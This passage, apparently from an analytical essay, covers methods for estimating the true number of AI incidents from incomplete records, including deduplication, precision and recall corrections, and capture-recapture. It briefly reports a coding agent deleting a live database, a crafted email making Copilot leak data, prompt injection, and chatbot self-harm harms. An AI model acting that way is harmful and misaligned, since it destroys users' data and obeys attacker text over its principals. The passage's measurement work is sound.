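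Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database that overcounts some harms probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them, because so many incidents go unreported. That holds here, since 110,025 is far below their estimate of 4 million harmful conversations. It might not hold for harms such as fatal robotaxi crashes, where nearly every event makes the news and a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

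### When two reports describe one incident

A robot at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline reported that 54 workers were treated, and another that 24 were sent to hospital. The AI Incident Database lists both articles as reports of a single incident.

The editors' guide of the AI Incident Database extends this rule to everything that follows from an event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice counts as another report on the original incident. The same applies to a lawsuit, a recall or an apology.

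This is harder for an automated system. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. As a safeguard, software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to group them. A death linked to a chatbot can make the news when it happens, when the family sues and when the company settles, so late articles probably account for a good part of the 77 matches.

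Sometimes even a careful person can't tell how the rule applies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and groups the hard cases by what made them ambiguous.

Harm that unfolds over a long period is hard to date and to divide into incidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations, as many children ended up in foster care. Editors can record this as one incident or as one for each family, and they have no obvious date to use in a count by year.

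The database may also include the same crash more than once. It has separate entries for several Tesla crashes, but the available reports often lack the technical details needed to tell crashes apart. Another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes. A crash that made the local news could therefore appear both in its own entry and in the investigation entry, while one that didn't might appear only in the latter.

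Some harms affect society and have no individual victim. For example, YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud videos most often to people who already doubted the result, and the database counts this as a single incident. Paeth and colleagues consider such harms perhaps the hardest to compare with other incidents.

The database has separate entries for Russia's AI disinformation campaign to weaken Western support for Ukraine and for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The guide now explicitly allows a campaign and one of its parts to have separate incident numbers if both records are useful and editors link them. This helps people look up examples, but counting incident numbers then double-counts some events.

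No correction factor can settle these cases, because the right count depends on whether the analyst is counting failures or victims. The Dutch scandal might be one failure, but an analyst who wants the number of families harmed needs a source other than the database.

### Tests and doubtful blame

When researchers provoke a chatbot into giving dangerous advice during a safety test, the result is evidence of a risk, but nobody has been hurt. The AI Incident Database's guide, revised in October 2026, normally excludes proofs of concept and failures that stay inside testing. But three of the 12 self-harm entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests.

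*The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers AI systems that act through software tools, includes demonstrations but labels them. In one record, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but there is no evidence that any customer lost data. Only 184 of the registry's 487 records (38%) involve actual harm.

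That 38% averages two very different groups. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and spontaneous safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. If next year brings 100 new records of the first kind and 400 of the second, applying each group's own rate gives about 96 harmful events, while applying the overall 38% gives 189. The overall rate could therefore make a year in which security researchers are unusually busy look twice as harmful as it was.

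Wrong attribution is harder to detect than a test, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI system. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether much the same harm would probably have occurred anyway. Paeth and colleagues point out that this question may be impossible to answer. When a family alleges in court that a chatbot contributed to a suicide, even complete chat logs may not show whether the person would otherwise have lived. The database accepts allegations, so an entry for this case is correct under the database's definition, but a researcher counting harms that AI *caused* can't assume that the entry is one of them.

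Reports can also be wrong. A video that a newspaper calls a deepfake may be genuine, and the guide cautions that a detection tool's output may not be enough to call something AI-generated. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may have to reclassify or remove the incident, so counts for past years can fall as well as rise.

When attribution is doubtful, an analyst can give each record a probability of being a real AI harm and add the probabilities up, instead of making a yes-or-no decision on each one. Four records at 90%, 90%, 50% and 20% make an expected 2.5 incidents. If the probabilities are too speculative, the analyst can report the lowest and highest results that the doubtful records allow. *The Agent Incident Registry* marks 113 records where the AI agent's causal role is debatable. Of the 380 records in which an agent acted, 33% involve real harm,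 and this share ranges from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are assigned.

### Record linkage

Record linkage means deciding which records refer to the same event. Software usually proposes likely pairs based on shared links, names, dates or wording, and scores each pair. An editor or a program then merges the pairs that score above a threshold.

When duplicate records are matched, a false match merges two distinct events and lowers the count, while a missed match leaves one event as two records and raises it. A stricter matching threshold gives fewer false matches but more missed ones. If 100 records describe 80 events, a strict rule might find 10 of the 20 duplicates and make no false matches, leaving a count of 90. A loose rule might find all 20 but also wrongly merge 8 events into others, for a count of 72. A rule that finds 15 duplicates and wrongly merges 5 events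 gives exactly 80, even though 5 events are missing and 5 duplicates remain, so a correct total is poor evidence that the records were matched correctly. Both kinds of error also distort the overlap between lists, and therefore any estimate of unseen incidents based on it.

False matches are a serious risk because there are so many pairs of reports to compare. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Comparing every report with every other means checking about 7.2 million pairs. A program that wrongly matched only one pair in 100,000 would still make about 70 false matches, and each could add other reports that match either report in the pair.

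Russo and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons by matching reports to incidents. Their program turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the known incidents by their similarity to a new report. Using the full text of reports improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points over titles alone. This should work well for the bear repellent incident, since the two articles share many unusual words even though their headlines give different numbers of workers.

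The program leaves the final decision to an editor. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the results show how well the program finds an existing match but give little evidence of whether it can recognize a new incident. The guide's rule for merging company names, "similarity is not identity", also applies to crashes. The Tesla crashes would be a hard case, because two crashes a week apart can produce nearly identical articles.

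For the Agent Incident Registry, the researchers gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. A curator reviewed every link that the matching rules proposed. This review is good at catching false matches but can't catch missed ones, because nobody looks at pairs that the rules didn't propose. Any remaining matching errors therefore probably make the count slightly too high. An analyst could check this by reading a random sample of the pairs that scored just below the matching threshold.

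### Correcting for precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged records that are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged. If y is the number of records, y × precision of them are real. If N is the true number of cases, N × recall of them are in the register. These two expressions describe the same records, so

N = y × precision / recall

Duplicates fit into this formula if the analyst treats every record of an incident after the first as false. The precision of the OECD matches for 2025 is then 3/77, or about 4%. Recall equals the recording probability p if it covers all the incidents that happened, not just those that some database could have picked up.

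Suppose a register contains 200 records of errors by AI scribes. A reviewer checks a random sample of 50 and finds that 40 are real, so precision is about 80%. Independent audits at a few clinics found 30 errors, of which 12 are in the register, so recall is about 40%. The estimate is therefore 200 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 400 errors. Correcting only for recall would have given 500, and correcting only for precision would have given 160.

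Both shares come from small samples. Starting from uniform priors, the reviewer's check gives a Beta(41, 11) distribution for precision and the audits give Beta(13, 19) for recall. Applying the formula to many random draws from both gives a 90% interval of about 280 to 600 errors, before allowing for chance in the count itself. The interval would be about 340 to 430 if only precision were uncertain, and about 290 to 590 if only recall were. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from recall, so more audits would improve the estimate, while another week of checking records would barely change it.

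This is partly because the audits found only 30 errors, but low shares are also harder to measure in relative terms. For a share q estimated from n cases, the relative standard error is about √((1 − q)/(qn)), which is 7% for the precision in the example and 22% for the recall. In AI registers, recall is usually lower than precision, often far lower. Cleaning the chatbot matches reduced their number by a factor of 26, but getting from three cases to 4 million harmful conversations would mean multiplying by more than a million.

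### The OWASP incident ranking

Lambros and Wilson applied both corrections to security incidents involving language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks the top ten risks for such models. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead that project, wanted to compare OWASP's expert ranking with real incidents. The 7,714 records they collected yielded 6,639 labelled incidents. Of these, 342 came from AIAAIC's collection of AI harms, which reads more like news than the vulnerability databases that supplied the rest.

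Precision, the share of records that were real cases, varied widely between the 20 categories. It was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a model, and 13% for weaknesses in the specialised databases that many chatbots search for relevant text. For one category, Lambros and Wilson had checked only a single record, so its precision could be anywhere from 3% to 78%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether correcting for precision raises or lowers counts. One passage says that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. A later passage describes the correction as a "moderate downward nudge" for categories above 50% precision, and as larger than the reading itself for those below 50%. Under the formula, precision can only lower a count, and lower precision means a bigger cut. At 13% precision, the correction removes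 87% of the records, but it can never exceed the reading. A category's count can still rise overall, but only if its recall is lower than its precision. The first passage may be describing this combined effect, though the reason it gives applies only to precision. The code is public, so anyone who wants to rely on the ranks can check what the model does.

Recall affects the result more than precision does, but for news-type records it rests mostly on the Beta(1, 101) prior, which assumes recall of about 1%. Lambros and Wilson hadn't checked precision among these records either, so they gave it a uniform prior. Under these two priors alone, 10 news-type records imply between about 50 and 9,800 real cases (90% interval), with a median of about 630. The mean is infinite, for the same reason as with the uniform prior on p in the previous section. Lambros and Wilson rank categories by their medians,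 so the infinite mean doesn't appear in their ranking.

Suppose one category has 300 vulnerability records, with 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has 10 news-type records, with 50% precision and 1% recall. The corrected counts are 450 and 500, so the second category ranks higher. But nobody has measured recall among news-type records, and if it were 10% instead, the second count would be 50 and the first category would rank higher.

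Something similar could explain the largest disagreement in the paper, which is that misinformation ranks second by incidents but thirteenth by expert vote. Its high incident rank depends on the news-type records. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this weakness. Their combined ranking gives the incident data only a quarter of the weight, which seems wise.

The measured precision depends heavily on one person's judgement. A single reviewer, one of the authors, labelled 1,200 incidents as an answer key, first without seeing the models' labels and then again after seeing them. The first labels disagreed with the models' consensus in 75% of cases and the final labels in 46% (553 cases), so the reviewer switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases. Some of those changes surely fixed mistakes, but others may have been made only because the three models agreed, which would make the measured precision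 too high.

Lambros and Wilson also had four other classifiers label the same incidents and found no reliable improvement in the ranking. This partly supports their choice of classifier, but they scored every version against the same reviewer's answers, and the test can't distinguish a recall of 1% from one of 10% among news-type records. Measuring a recall of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take nearly 10,000 incidents known from another source.

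## Measuring the missing share against a fuller record

The clinic audits in the scribe example found 30 errors, 12 of which were in the register. Audits like these are the most direct way to estimate the recording probability p. An analyst takes a sample of the activity, searches it so thoroughly that nearly every incident turns up, and checks how many of those incidents the ordinary record also contains. If the search finds m incidents and r of them are in the record, the estimates are

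p = r/m and N = y/p

where y is the number of genuine incidents in the whole record and N is the true number. In these terms, the relative standard error from the previous section is √((1 − p)/r), or roughly 1/√r when p is small. A search that finds hundreds of incidents can therefore still give a poor estimate if few of them are in the record.

Epidemiologists call 1/p a multiplication factor. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and 55% of those patients appear in the official statistics. A thousand reported cases then represent about 3,400 infections. A researcher who compared the statistics with doctors' files would find that 55% of patients were reported and estimate only 1,800 infections, because people who didn't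 see a doctor are in neither record.

A search that misses some incidents has a similar effect. Suppose AI scribes make 1,000 errors and auditors can spot 600 of them. The register contains 120 of those 600, but only 20 of the 400 that the auditors can't spot. The audit gives a p of 20% when the true figure is 14%, so dividing the 140 records by p gives an estimate of 700 errors instead of 1,000. Errors that auditors overlook are usually hard for everyone else to notice too, so validation studies tend to overestimate p. Capture-recapture methods use the overlap between the two records to estimate how many cases both miss.

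### Hospital charts and incident reports

The best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals keep detailed notes on every patient, which reviewers can search for unreported harm. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers screened the records of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. Physicians then examined the 420 cases with possible signs of harm and identified 302 harmful events, such as infections and severe bleeding. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems. The hospitals answered for 293 events, of which 40 (14%) were in the systems. If the events are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the correction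 factor is about 6 to 9.

Staff forgetting to file a report explains only part of the gap. Hospital administrators said staff probably didn't see 62% of all the events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff commonly report but hadn't in that case. If staff had reported all of those, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%.

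The sequel, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, came out in July 2025 and covered 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the breakdown for the 266 events that hospitals answered for: 94 (35%) were in their systems, 49% were not, and HHS OIG couldn't tell for the remaining 16%. Hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of these events, which may be less than the half that the HHS OIG title suggests.

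HHS OIG thinks that is a big improvement on 14%, but the two studies measured different records. Nurses had filed reports on 31 of the 40 events captured in the earlier study. In the later one, hospitals had flagged most captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Hospitals may have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming any more likely to report it.

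HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that hospitals reported 5 of those 15. With so few cases, the 90% interval for the compliance rate runs from 18% to 55%, assuming a uniform prior. Hospitals reported another 7 events voluntarily, so they told outside bodies about 12 of the 266 events, or under 5%. That figure leaves out reports to patient safety organisations, which are confidential by law. The unreported events included a death that the reviewers blamed on a five-day delay before surgery.

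A Dutch study found that an even lower share of adverse events had been reported. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used a review of 5,375 patient records at 14 hospitals, in which nurses looked for 18 warning signs and physicians then read the suspicious cases. The review found 498 adverse events, of which only 18 (3.6%) appeared in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints or legal claims, including 10 in staff incident reports.

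The 90% interval for this share is about 2.5% to 5.3%, which gives a correction factor of 19 to 40. The study found almost 17 times as many events as the scribe audits, but it is no more precise in relative terms because it had only 18 matches.

The Dutch study also shows that the estimate depends on careful matching. The researchers first linked reports to patients, and found reports about 62 patients who had suffered 70 adverse events in total. When they compared the descriptions, most of the reports concerned something other than those events. Matching on patients alone would have given a share of 14%, four times too high. The researchers' final share could still be too low, because they had to exclude 1,236 of the 10,668 reports, some because they were anonymous or didn't concern a specific patient.

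### Do worse events get reported more?

Mengesha and colleagues rank AI incidents on the assumption that dramatic harm is more likely to reach a public database. The hospital studies give little evidence that severe events are also more likely to be reported at the source. This matters for risk estimates because the worst events count most in them.

In the 2012 study, staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability, or 11%, compared with 14% of all the others. A broader comparison of serious and temporary harm found no significant difference either (HHS OIG, p = 0.74). With only 18 events, the 90% interval for the reporting rate of the worst events runs from 4% to 30%, so staff could be from about a third as likely to twice as likely to report them as other events. The later study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary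 ones.

The reported Dutch events were somewhat more severe on average than the unreported ones, at 5.3 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues calculated that their study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of that size, so it can't rule out a severity effect. The sample also overrepresented patients who had died, with up to 200 per hospital. If severe events are reported more often, the 3.6% reporting rate is too high for hospital patients in general.

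Whether staff reported an event depended far more on its type than on its severity. In the 2012 study, staff reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and everybody recognises it as an incident, whereas an infection develops over days and can look like bad luck. This fits the ranking of AI incidents, in which slow harms place low.

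### Adverse drug reactions

Doctors, patients and drug companies can report suspected side effects to national databases. These spontaneous reports are more like submissions to an AI incident database than a hospital's internal reports are, because nobody goes looking for cases.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that put underreporting as high as 94%, measured against studies that actively monitored patients. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers 2012 to 2021, cites a 2006 estimate that only 5–10% of reactions get reported. Even if that range is right, the correction factor could be anywhere from 10 to 20. The estimate may also be out of date. Changes to European law that took effect from 2012 seem to have led patients and their relatives to report many more minor reactions,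 so applying the 2006 share to a recent count could badly overestimate minor reactions.

Severe reactions can also go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off, is often fatal. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. At one Australian centre, however, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Doctors at that centre may have taken a special interest in drug reactions. If so, its reporting rate is a poor guide to the rate in the rest of the country.

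When individual cases can't be matched, comparing rates can be a substitute. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two kinds of eye drops in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They divided the spontaneous reports by the number of daily doses sold, and the reactions found in an active surveillance study by the number of doses its participants used. The ratio of the two rates estimates p. This method assumes that the participants resemble ordinary users, and that people use the doses they buy.

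### When a low count is good for business

US nursing homes must record falls with major injury in their residents' assessments, and the government website Care Compare publishes the resulting fall rates for families choosing a home. Hospitals bill Medicare for treating the injuries, so HHS OIG could look for serious falls in the bills and check whether the nursing homes had recorded them.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report these falls. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found the same pattern among agencies that care for people at home, which failed to report 55% of falls. In both settings, for-profit providers were worse at reporting.

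Published rates can rank providers in the wrong order when some report a larger share of their incidents than others. If a care home has 10 serious falls per 100 residents and reports 30% of them, its published rate is 3 per 100. A home with 5 serious falls per 100 residents that reports 90% of them has a published rate of 4.5, so it looks more dangerous even though its true rate is half as high.

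The link between low published rates and poor reporting doesn't prove that anyone hid falls on purpose, because a home that forgets to report falls will also have a low published rate. The worse record of for-profit providers is more suggestive of deliberate hiding, but they may differ in staffing or in the patients they take. Still, hospital staff reported every fall in the 2012 sample to a system meant for internal learning, while nursing homes left 43% of serious falls out of a record used to calculate a public score.

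A company can also influence how serious a reported event looks. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the surgical robot reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed. In 160 of the reports, the text described a patient injury, but the filer had labelled the event a malfunction or "other".

The confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System is designed to remove the incentive to stay silent about mistakes. It is run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty. This brings in detailed accounts of mistakes that investigators would otherwise never hear about. The protection from penalties also helps explain why NASA warns against using the number of reports to measure how often mistakes happen. A pilot who strayed from the assigned altitude has more reason to file if they think a controller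 noticed than if nobody did. Stricter enforcement could therefore increase the number of reports without any change in how pilots fly.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try to serve both learning and accountability, because fines discourage people from reporting voluntarily. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, runs at least eight separate voluntary programmes for groups including pilots, flight attendants and mechanics.

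Some aviation records are nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff supply 7%. Bird strikes are also unusually easy to report. They often leave a dent or remains, several people may know about them, and nobody is blamed. Conditions are almost the opposite for an AI company reporting that its chatbot encouraged a suicide.

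### Using the share in another setting

A validation study measures p for one record, one kind of event and one group of reporters. The table shows how much the results can differ.

| Events found by the fuller search | Ordinary record | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to US hospital patients, 2008 | Hospitals' incident reports | 14% |
| The same events | State reporting systems | 1% |
| Harm to US hospital patients, 2018 | Hospitals' incident and surveillance systems | 35–51% |
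| Harm to Dutch hospital patients, 2004 | Staff reports, complaints and claims | 3.6% |
| A severe skin reaction in Canada | National drug monitoring programme | 4% |
| Severe skin reactions at one Australian centre | Drug reaction reports | 72% |
| Serious falls in US nursing homes | Residents' assessments | 57% |
| Serious falls among US home health patients | Patients' assessments | 45% |

Gibbons and colleagues reached the same conclusion for two common food-borne infections, salmonella and campylobacter. The correction factors varied so much that the right one often depends on the disease, the country, and the patient's age and sex. They also warn against applying a factor calculated for one type of data to another, such as using a factor for official notifications to correct laboratory counts.

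Even within one country and one reporting rule, p can vary a lot. NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), from an advocacy group, reports that the share of serious falls missing from nursing home records ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. Correcting both counts with the national average would overstate South Dakota's falls by about 40% and understate Washington's by nearly 40%.

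The size of a validation sample does not indicate how much p varies between places. HHS OIG identified about 42,000 falls, enough to estimate the national share to within half a percentage point. But if p varies between states roughly as the two extremes suggest, following a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, the 90% range for an unstudied state is about 40% to 73%. That wider range is the appropriate prior for p in a new place. An analyst with only one validation study has no data on how much p varies and has to guess.

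Correcting each type of event separately helps if settings differ only in their mix of events, as when one hospital has many catheter infections and few falls. It doesn't help when reporters behave differently from one setting to another, as they seem to in South Dakota and Washington.

Comparing settings by their raw reports has the same problem. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) says that regulators in England have used incident reports to assess hospitals, although a high number may only mean that staff are conscientious about reporting.

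### Driverless cars and human drivers

Road safety researchers who compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers face underreporting for both. The human crash rate usually comes from police records, and people often don't call the police over a dented bumper. Insurance claims and driver surveys can serve as fuller records, but neither is complete.

The choice of records can reverse the conclusion. Abraham and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. To take two illustrative shares, if people report 70% of crashes to the police, the true rate is 3.0 per million miles, and if they report 40%, it is 5.3.

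Abraham and colleagues divided 39 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database by the 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024. This gives 1.67 incidents per million miles, slightly below the rate for human drivers. They advise caution because some of the incidents happened in other states and others were near misses or software faults that no human driver would report.

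California's own files imply a much higher collision rate than news reports do, very roughly 20 per million miles. They contain 793 collision reports, or around 10 a month since the start of 2019. Driverless cars look three times as safe as people if the comparison uses news reports for the cars and assumes that the police miss 60% of human crashes, but almost ten times as dangerous if it uses the state's files and assumes that the police record every human crash.

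Neither comparison is fair, because the companies must report every scrape, including those too minor for a human driver to report. A better comparison would use only crashes serious enough that both records include nearly all of them, such as those that set off an airbag. The correction for underreporting would then be small, but there would be few crashes to compare.

### Can news reports stand in for mandatory ones?

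California's reporting rules set a ten-day deadline and penalties, and the state's files cover at least one kind of AI incident, collisions, more fully than a news-based incident database does. Abraham and colleagues used the files for a rare test of such a database, checking whether it could show when collisions were becoming more or less common.

The study used 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, based on 565 news reports from July 2014 to February 2025. From 2019 on, these incidents correlated only weakly with the state's monthly numbers, at 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage barely raised the correlation. It was highest with a two-month shift, at 0.20, but even this was not statistically significant.

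Some of this weakness is unavoidable in a record with a low p. If each collision has the same independent chance p of reaching the database, the expected correlation between the two monthly counts is about

√(ps² / (ps² + (1 − p)M))

where M is the average number of collisions a month and s² is their variance. The database can't have contained much more than 8% of California's collisions, since 39 incidents is about 8% of the roughly 480 collisions expected over the same period. With p at 8%, M at 10 and an assumed standard deviation of 5, the expected correlation is only 0.42. A record that missed 92% of collisions completely at random would therefore already look like a poor guide to the monthly numbers.

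The observed correlation was lower still. With 74 months of data, its 90% interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.31, so random omission is probably not the whole explanation. One reason for the low correlation is that the database covers more than California and more than collisions. Its three most serious entries in the study include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance software, and a navigation app that directed drivers towards wildfires. Another reason is that news coverage doesn't simply follow the number of collisions. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company stopped operating. Its collisions in the state's files fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, while the number of incidents in the database, if anything, rose.

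Abraham and colleagues also used each record separately to sort every month into one of six phases, from no known incidents to frequent and uncontrolled ones. The two versions agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the shifts in level that a change-point model found in the state's data were also absent from the news record.

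The exact figures are in some doubt because the paper gives the overlap between the two series as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. If the extra 11 months come from after the news data ended, they would count as months without incidents and could distort both the correlation and the agreement. This seems unlikely to turn a weak relationship into a strong one.

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can still learn a lot from the database. Setting aside the incidents involving Teslas, they read the rest and picked out Waymo's first collision in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. Their argument is plausible, but this wasn't a blind test, because they already knew the history and had the state's figures. A stronger test would give experts news reports on a less familiar technology and withhold the official record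 until they had drawn their conclusions.

The study doesn't measure p, because nobody matched the individual incidents to collision reports. Matching them would be a small job, since only 39 incidents fall in the period with mileage data. It would also show which collisions make the news, which would give separate values of p for injuries and minor scrapes.

Even California's files may be incomplete. US hospitals reported only a third of the events they knew about and were required to report. Collisions on public roads are harder to conceal, because there are often witnesses, another driver and an insurer, but a company might still overlook light contact that left no mark.

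### Finding a fuller record for AI

Most AI harms have no record comparable to hospital charts or California's collision files. How hard it would be to create one depends on how common the harm is and how often it gets recorded.

Harm in hospitals is common, so reviewing 780 patients was enough to find 302 events. If AI scribes make 20 harmful false entries per million notes, finding 30 would require checking about 1.5 million notes against recordings of the appointments. Software could do the first pass, as the Dutch nurses did with their list of warning signs, and doctors could review the notes it flagged. But the fuller record would then omit any errors the software missed. Checking a sample of the unflagged notes would be a weak safeguard, because even if doctors read 10,000 of them and found no harmful false entries, the rate among unflagged notes could still be as high as 300 per million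 (95% upper limit), or 15 times the assumed rate.

Chatbots have the opposite problem. If Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for suicide and self-harm are right, reviewers reading 1,000 conversations in which users sought support would find over 300 harmful responses. But so few harmful responses reach the AI Incident Database that reviewers would need to find more than 3 million to expect even 10 matches. Comparing rates, as in the eye drop study, is the only practical option when p is this low.

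Chat logs also miss harm that happens after the user closes the window. British researchers faced a similar gap in counting stomach bugs, since most people who get one never see a doctor. Gibbons and colleagues describe how the researchers asked volunteers every week, by email or postcard, whether they had been ill, and requested a stool sample from those who had. A panel of chatbot users could answer similar questions about money lost to bad advice or a crisis that a chatbot made worse. The panel would only pick up harms that people recognise and are willing to admit to, and it would need to be very large to find rare ones.

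Another approach is to use a closely observed group to estimate what is missed in others. Sweden recorded salmonella infections in its returning tourists wherever they caught them, so researchers used those cases to estimate how many infections other European countries missed. Data from a hospital chain that records every appointment and checks its AI scribe's notes could similarly be used to estimate the errors missed at clinics that use the same software without checking the notes. These estimates can be wrong because the groups differ in other ways. Tourists don't eat like residents, and a hospital that checks everything probably also trains its doctors better.

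Billing data made the nursing home studies possible because hospitals had their own reason to document the injuries they treated. Insurance claims, refunds and fraud reports to banks might provide a similar check on counts of some AI harms, but only if they record that an AI system was involved. Few of the people who complete these records currently have any reason to include that.

Whoever builds the fuller record also has to decide what counts as harm. In the later Fierce Healthcare figures, hospital staff hadn't reported 46% of the missing events because they didn't consider them harmful, and HHS OIG found those events only because its own physicians judged whether harm had occurred. If an AI developer searched its logs with the same narrow definition of harm it uses for reporting, similar cases would be missing from both records, and its estimate of p would be too high.

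## Estimating unseen incidents from overlapping lists

An audit gives a good estimate of the missing share only if it finds nearly every incident in its sample. Capture-recapture can estimate the missing share from two lists that both have large gaps, as long as the gaps in one are unrelated to the gaps in the other. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If half of a later catch has marks, they conclude that they marked about half of all the fish.

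### From two lists to a total

Suppose a health regulator recorded 60 harmful errors by AI scribes last year, an insurer recorded 40, and 20 of these errors are in both files. The regulator therefore has half of the errors the insurer recorded. If it also has half of all errors, there were 120 in total. The two files together contain 80 different errors, so 40 are in neither.

If the lists contain A and B incidents and have C in common, the estimated total is

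N = A × B / C

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. It is the same calculation as for an audit, with the insurer's file in place of the auditors' search. The insurer's file can be far from complete, but the regulator must have caught the same share of the errors in it as of the errors missing from it.

The formula is unreliable when the overlap is small. If there are 12 errors in all, and files of 6 and 4 each contain a random selection of them, there is a 3% chance that the files have nothing in common. The estimate is then infinite, which makes the average estimate infinite too. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count:

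N = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (C + 1) − 1

In the example with 12 errors, Chapman's estimates average 11.9. For the files of 60 and 40, the formula gives 118 instead of 120. The standard error is √[(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − C)(B − C) / ((C + 1)²(C + 2))], or about 14, so the 90% interval is roughly 94 to 142.

Chapman's formula gives a number even when the lists can't support a sensible estimate. Durusoy and Karababa (2010), in *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, compared the cases that doctors reported to the health authority with positive laboratory results. For measles, they had 272 reports and 5 laboratory results, with no patient in common. The formula would give 1,637 cases, but Durusoy and Karababa didn't calculate an estimate. About three quarters of the reports came from health centres that did no laboratory testing for measles,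 so the two lists mostly covered different patients.

### Four assumptions

The estimator assumes a closed population, correct matching, independent lists and an equal chance of capture. AI incident records put all four in doubt.

A closed population means that both lists cover the same set of incidents, in the same place and period and under the same definition. If 20 of the insurer's 40 errors came from a year that the regulator's file doesn't cover, the comparison should include only the other 20, all of which are among the regulator's 60. The estimate would then be 60, half the original figure. The period is easy to get wrong with AI databases because some date an incident by when the harm began and others by when the news came out. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the recorded date was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of them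 it was at least 485 days after.

The estimate depends on matching records correctly because it divides by the number found on both lists. Failing to match 10 of the 20 shared errors would double the estimate to 240. In *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries*, Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues (2012) estimated 380 road deaths in a district of Malawi from 143 police records and 97 hospital records, 36 of them shared. Nearly half of the hospital records had no age, and the estimate more than doubled when the researchers required ages to match.

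Independence means being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. It fails if the regulator tells the insurer about every complaint. Equal capture means every incident has the same chance of being on a given list. The estimator still works if only one list meets this condition, but it fails if the incidents most likely to be on one list are also the most likely to be on the other.

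### What dependence does

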